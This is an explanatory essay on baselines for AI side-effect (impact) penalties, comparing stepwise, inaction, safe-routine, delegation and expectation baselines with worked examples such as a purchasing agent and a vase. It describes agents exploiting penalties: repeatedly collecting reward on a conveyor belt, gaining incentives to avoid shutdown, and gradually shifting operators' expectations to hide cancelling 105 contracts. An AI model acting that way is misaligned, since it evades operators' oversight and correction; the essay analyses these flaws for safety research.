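The disadvantage appears when the agent starts something it should later stop, such as when it opens its front door to go to the store. In Krakovna and colleagues' formal version of this example, the wind knocks over a vase in the house if the agent leaves the door open.

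With a stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent incurs a penalty of, say, 10 points for the vase as soon as it opens the door, even if it is about to close it, because the vase breaks in the simulated future where the agent does nothing more. Once the agent is outside, the open door is part of the reference world and the vase will break there by default, so the agent can walk away without further penalty.

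| Comparison | Leaves the door open | Closes the door |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, counting losses only | 10 | 10 |
| Stepwise, counting gains and losses | 10 | 20 |
| Inaction since the start | 10 | 0 |

In the first row, closing the door doesn't lower the penalty and takes an extra step, so an agent trying to finish quickly leaves it open. In the second row, saving the vase counts as a change from a world in which it breaks. Only the inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to close the door.

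The same thing happens in another of Vika's examples, where an agent accelerates along a straight road. From then on, a no-op carries it through a red light and into a pedestrian. The agent incurs the penalty for hitting the pedestrian when it accelerates. By the time it reaches the light, hitting the pedestrian is the default, and braking would probably add to the penalty. In the comments, Armstrong calls the stepwise penalty time-inconsistent. The pedestrian's death counts as the agent's impact before it accelerates, but not once it reaches the light.

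### Krakovna's change of mind

Krakovna told AXRP that when she wrote her paper on relative reachability, she thought the stepwise baseline was clearly better because it gave the agent no reason to put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. By 2020, she had concluded from the door example that it is sometimes good for an agent to undo its own effects, and she and her colleagues recommended running the baseline from the start of the episode.

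She had also become less enthusiastic about the conveyor-belt test. In its first version, the agent took the vase off the belt and put it back over and over, collecting the reward each time. She fixed this by having the belt carry the vase out of the agent's reach, which she calls a hack. She later thought the real fault was rewarding the agent for removing the vase from the belt instead of for keeping it whole.

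Not everyone has followed her. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) still compares each action with one step of inaction. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on AUP, the method that introduced the stepwise baseline. It allows other scoring functions in place of Q-values and adjusts the penalty's weight, λ, while the agent is running. Adjusting the weight could help if restarts shrank every impact by the same factor and that factor changed over time. It wouldn't help with the door, because a stepwise baseline penalizes closing it at least as much as leaving it open, whatever the weight.

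### Restarting the baseline after each subtask

The compromise in Vika's post is to restart the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a reward for its task. The reference world is then the one that would have resulted if the agent had been idle since its last reward. Comparing the present with the rewarded moment itself would instead be a starting-state baseline, which would again give the agent a reason to interfere with other people's changes.

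Restarting the baseline also makes the agent's idleness less alarming, because people expect an agent to stop when it has finished a job. Suppose the purchasing agent earns a reward each evening for completing the day's orders. In the reference world, it finishes Monday's orders and then does nothing. The operators have no reason to wonder about this until Tuesday's orders are due, and by Tuesday evening the baseline has restarted. If they need two days to notice that an agent is idle, the comparison never includes their reaction, although it would if each job took two weeks.

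The designers have to know which rewards mark the end of a job. Vika assumes that rewards are rare and that the designers haven't added small ones for progress. In the door example, the agent earns its reward at the store, so the baseline doesn't restart until then, and the agent still has a reason to close the door. If the designers also reward it for getting out of the house, the baseline restarts while the door is open. A rollout at that moment would penalize the agent for the vase, but closing the door afterward would no longer reduce the penalty.

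Krakovna called such restarts "ad hoc" in the AXRP interview. But she wasn't satisfied with an inaction baseline that never restarts either, because the world in which the agent has always been idle becomes less and less like the actual one. If a purchasing agent has worked for a year, for example, the company in that idle world would have replaced it eleven months ago. She thought there might be no elegant baseline.

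Her other suggestion was to keep the inaction baseline and reward the agent in every state where the task is complete. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore the side effects of the finished work. Many tasks also have no finished state. The purchasing agent, for example, earns rewards week after week. An agent that keeps earning rewards while the task stays complete also has a new reason to avoid shutdown, which is a serious drawback if the operators normally switch an agent off when it has finished.

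With any of these baselines, the agent must predict what happens when it does nothing. In the 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues let it learn this from its own no-ops. If it had never tried a no-op in some state, it assumed that the state would stay the same. This worked about as well as an exact model in their small grids, where nobody reacts to the agent. Among real operators, an agent that had never been idle on a working day would assume that nobody responds, so it would accidentally use a quiet reference world. After its first outage, it would know about restarts, and the measured impact of all its plans could suddenly fall.

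### A safe routine

Designers can also have the agent in the reference world follow a safe policy instead of doing nothing. Lindner and colleagues argue that the baseline should represent such a policy, because doing nothing is often unsafe. Unlike a cleaning robot, which can stop at any time, an agent driving on a highway can't safely do nothing. The problem is worst with the stepwise baseline, which compares each action with letting go of the wheel at that step. Starting the inaction earlier doesn't always help. If the agent takes over a moving car from a human driver, the car crashes even in a baseline where the agent never acts.

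If the reference world contains a crash, a penalty on both gains and losses counts ordinary steering as an enormous impact because it prevents the crash. A penalty on losses alone would let the AI scrape another car without being penalized, because a scrape is no loss compared with a crash.

An experiment by Tong and colleagues shows how penalizing an agent for departures from inaction can discourage a rescue. A person is trapped in a large vat, and the agent can free them only by smashing it, which is irreversible. The agent's task is to reach a goal square, and in one version the vat stands on the shortest route. Without a penalty, the agent smashed the vat as a shortcut and so freed the person in about 99% of episodes. With a penalty measured against one step of inaction, it did so in 0.3%. The person would also stay trapped if the agent did nothing, so leaving them there adds nothing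 to the penalty, while breaking the vat does. When the researchers added a reward for improving the person's prospects, the rate rose to 99.8%.

Krakovna disagrees about what the baseline is for. In the comments on her post, she says it represents what happens by default, not what should happen, which designers usually can't specify without human input for each environment. Turner raises the same objection, asking how anyone would know what should happen. Lindner and colleagues partly agree. They say experts could design a safe policy, but that this takes a long time and isn't always feasible, and they call the problem open for tasks that need continuous control.

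A safe routine is easier to define for the purchasing agent. It might be to renew contracts as they expire, reorder the usual stock and cancel nothing. Operators in that world see the agent working, so they have no reason to look for a fault or restart it. Compared with this routine, the plan to cancel 40 contracts has an impact of 40. An order for screws has no impact because the routine places the same order. People in the reference world can also behave normally for months without the factory running out of supplies.

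The change also affects how the penalty protects people. An agent that scores 0 for doing nothing will never choose a plan with a penalty above its maximum task reward of 1. Once the reference is a routine, doing nothing may carry a penalty, because an idle agent doesn't order the screws, but the agent can fall back on the routine instead. The routine has no penalty by definition. If it earns 0.6, the agent will never choose a plan with a penalty above 0.4, since that plan would score less than 0.6. A more useful routine therefore makes the limit tighter, but the penalty doesn't count any harm that is part of the routine.

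Operators may still react to a mediocre routine. If the agent keeps renewing bad contracts for six months, the company will probably look for a better agent, which may cancel 38 of the contracts. This reaction takes much longer than a restart, so it matters mainly when the comparison covers a long period.

Whoever chooses the routine may also benefit from a convenient choice. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which is about pricing the side effects of AI agents' actions, addresses this with a contract that names a default in advance for each intended action. The default is the available action that serves the same purpose while committing the agent to as little as possible in the outside world. Because the operator can't choose the default after seeing the price, they can't pick one that makes the action look harmless. For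 the purchasing agent, the default might be to draft the 40 cancellation letters and leave them unsent, which its operators would be unlikely to mistake for a breakdown.

Turner suggests training the default instead of writing it. The designers would train a "dumber" policy that does roughly what normally happens, and compare the agent with it at every step. Such a policy could cover far more situations than a written default, but it may share a problem with KL regularization, a standard method for language models. In KL regularization, designers penalize an agent for how far its action probabilities depart from those of a trusted policy. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* demonstrates that this becomes unreliable for an advanced agent if the reference is only a model that predicts the trusted policy. One reason is that a good predictor has to assign some probability to strange behaviour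 in situations it has never seen. A learned default is therefore least trustworthy in unusual situations, where a capable agent could do the most damage.

In the same comments, a reader proposed using the world as it is at this moment as a simpler reference. This needs no routine and gives the operators no time to react. Turner liked the idea but thought it would give the agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. The agent is on at this moment and could still avoid being switched off, so accepting a shutdown would count as a very large change.

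### Handing the task to a person

An agent can also openly stop working and tell a person to take over. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a setting where an agent can let an advisor choose its action at any time. The advisor knows the environment and the reward, while the agent initially knows neither. As Marklund and colleagues explain, the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy later used this kind of setting to define a reference value as the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to the human.

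The principle behind it is that an AI shouldn't make things worse than they would be if the user handled them alone. Let V_user be the value the user could expect from handling the task, and V_AI the value with the AI's help, both judged from the user's point of view. The AI is uncertain which of many possible worlds it is in, and it must keep the average shortfall over those worlds below a small number ε:

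E[max(0, V_user − V_AI)] ≤ ε.

Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In one the AI would do 10 points better than the user, and in the other 4 points worse. On average it would gain 3 points, but its average shortfall is 0.5 × 4 = 2, because gains in one world don't make up for losses in another. If ε is 1, the AI has to leave the task to the user until it learns more about which world it is in.

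The AI can stay close to this reference by imagining several things the user might do next and choosing the most promising. If the user would make a particular disastrous move at most 1% of the time, an AI that picks the best of five samples makes it at most 5% of the time. The AI needs a good model of the user's behaviour and honest reports from the user about how the work is going. A drug that cheers the user up would make those reports unreliable, but limiting the number of samples also limits the chance that the AI chooses such a trick.

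This rule compares how good two outcomes are, so it permits a huge change that leaves the user no worse off. Marklund and colleagues point out that work on side effects instead uses baselines to measure how much an agent changes the world. But designers could use the same imagined handover in an impact penalty.

The handover handles the open door well. If the person who takes over would close it, the vase survives in the reference world even after the agent has gone outside. The agent therefore incurs a 10-point penalty for leaving the door open and none for closing it. This works even when the comparison restarts at every step. Similarly, a driver who takes the wheel at the red light would brake. However, the person has to be ready, because handing a moving car to a sleeping passenger is no safer than a no-op.

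An announcement makes an agent's silence much less surprising to its operators. They don't suspect a loose connector, so the reference world no longer includes the 30 hours of searching for a fault. But they still have the work to do, and how they do it affects the measured impact. If a manager gets the contracts back and cancels the ten worst, the agent's plan to cancel 40 has an impact of 30. If the manager gives the list to another AI with the same instructions, that AI cancels 38 and the impact is 2. If the second response has a one in four chance, the reference world averages 17 cancellations and the impact is 23. Replacement still makes the effect look smaller, but by much less than automatic restarts do.

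The result also depends on how much the agent hands over. Its operators will probably think it careful if it returns one decision in twenty, but if it returns all of them, it is useless and they will soon replace it, even if it announces each handover. In a reference world where the agent always delegates, its operators would therefore probably replace it. Designers can avoid this by assuming that the agent hands over only the present decision and the work that follows directly from it.

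Even a single handover requires somebody to have time for it. If an agent makes thousands of decisions an hour, the people in the reference world would face a growing backlog, and the agent's ordinary activity would again look like a rescue.

Marklund and colleagues remove the agent from the reference world altogether. Their model has a separate rule for how the world changes when nobody deploys an agent. They illustrate this with Minecraft, a computer game in which players build things out of blocks. A human player has spent a long time building a city and goes on building if the designer decides not to add an AI player. Because the designer made that choice, nobody is waiting for a machine that fails to respond.

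But what people do instead still matters, as the definition of catastrophe in the same paper makes clear. It uses a second reference, the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. An agent's performance V is catastrophic to degree η if

V ≤ η · V_unrelated + (1 − η) · V_no agent.

In the grid example, V_unrelated is 0 and V_no agent is 7.8, of which 3.7 comes from improvements that people go on to make. An agent that achieves 3.9 is halfway between the two, so η can be as high as 0.5. If people without the agent would instead spend their time looking for another agent and improve nothing, V_no agent falls to 4.1, and the same performance is catastrophic only to degree 0.05. The designers can choose either assumption, but they must state it explicitly.

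### What people expected the agent to do

The last alternative uses a reference world in which the agent does what its operators expected. This could make sense if they react to an idle agent because they expected it to work. By construction, the agent doesn't surprise them in that world.

The argument for this comes from ordinary driving. If every other driver stopped acting at this moment, there would be crashes and traffic jams. Measured against that world, every driver who keeps driving has an enormous impact on you, which is not how people experience a trip to work. Measured against what you expected, normal driving has almost no impact, while a driver who falls asleep at the wheel has a large one.

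Defenders of inaction can respond by starting the inaction earlier, so that the other drivers never leave their garages. But people have no equivalent of the first step of an episode, so it is unclear when a person's inaction should start. The roads would then also be permanently empty, so every car that kept you from driving at 120 miles an hour would count as having an impact on you.

The expected world is as imaginary as the one in which the AI does nothing, and designers would have to ask people what they expect. People may not have a clear answer, since someone may be surprised by a colleague's behaviour and still think it was predictable. Different people may also expect different things. If the purchasing manager expected ten cancellations and the finance director expected 40, the agent's plan has an impact of 30 by the manager's expectation and none by the director's. The original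 argument was about what people mean when they call something impactful, and it left open whether a penalty should work this way.

A penalty based on expectation has a more serious weakness, because it excuses whatever people have come to expect. If the operators know that the agent regularly breaks the spending limit, breaking it again counts as no impact. Stopping out of caution when everyone expects the agent to continue does count as an impact, so the penalty could push the agent to carry on.

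The agent can also change what people expect. Suppose the operators always expect the purchasing agent to cancel as many contracts as it did the week before. It cancels five in the first week, ten in the second, fifteen in the third, and so on, so its measured impact is 5 every week. After six weeks it has cancelled 105 of the company's 120 contracts, with a total measured impact of 30. Designers could prevent this by writing down the operators' expectations before the agent starts, but those written expectations would leave out every situation nobody had foreseen.
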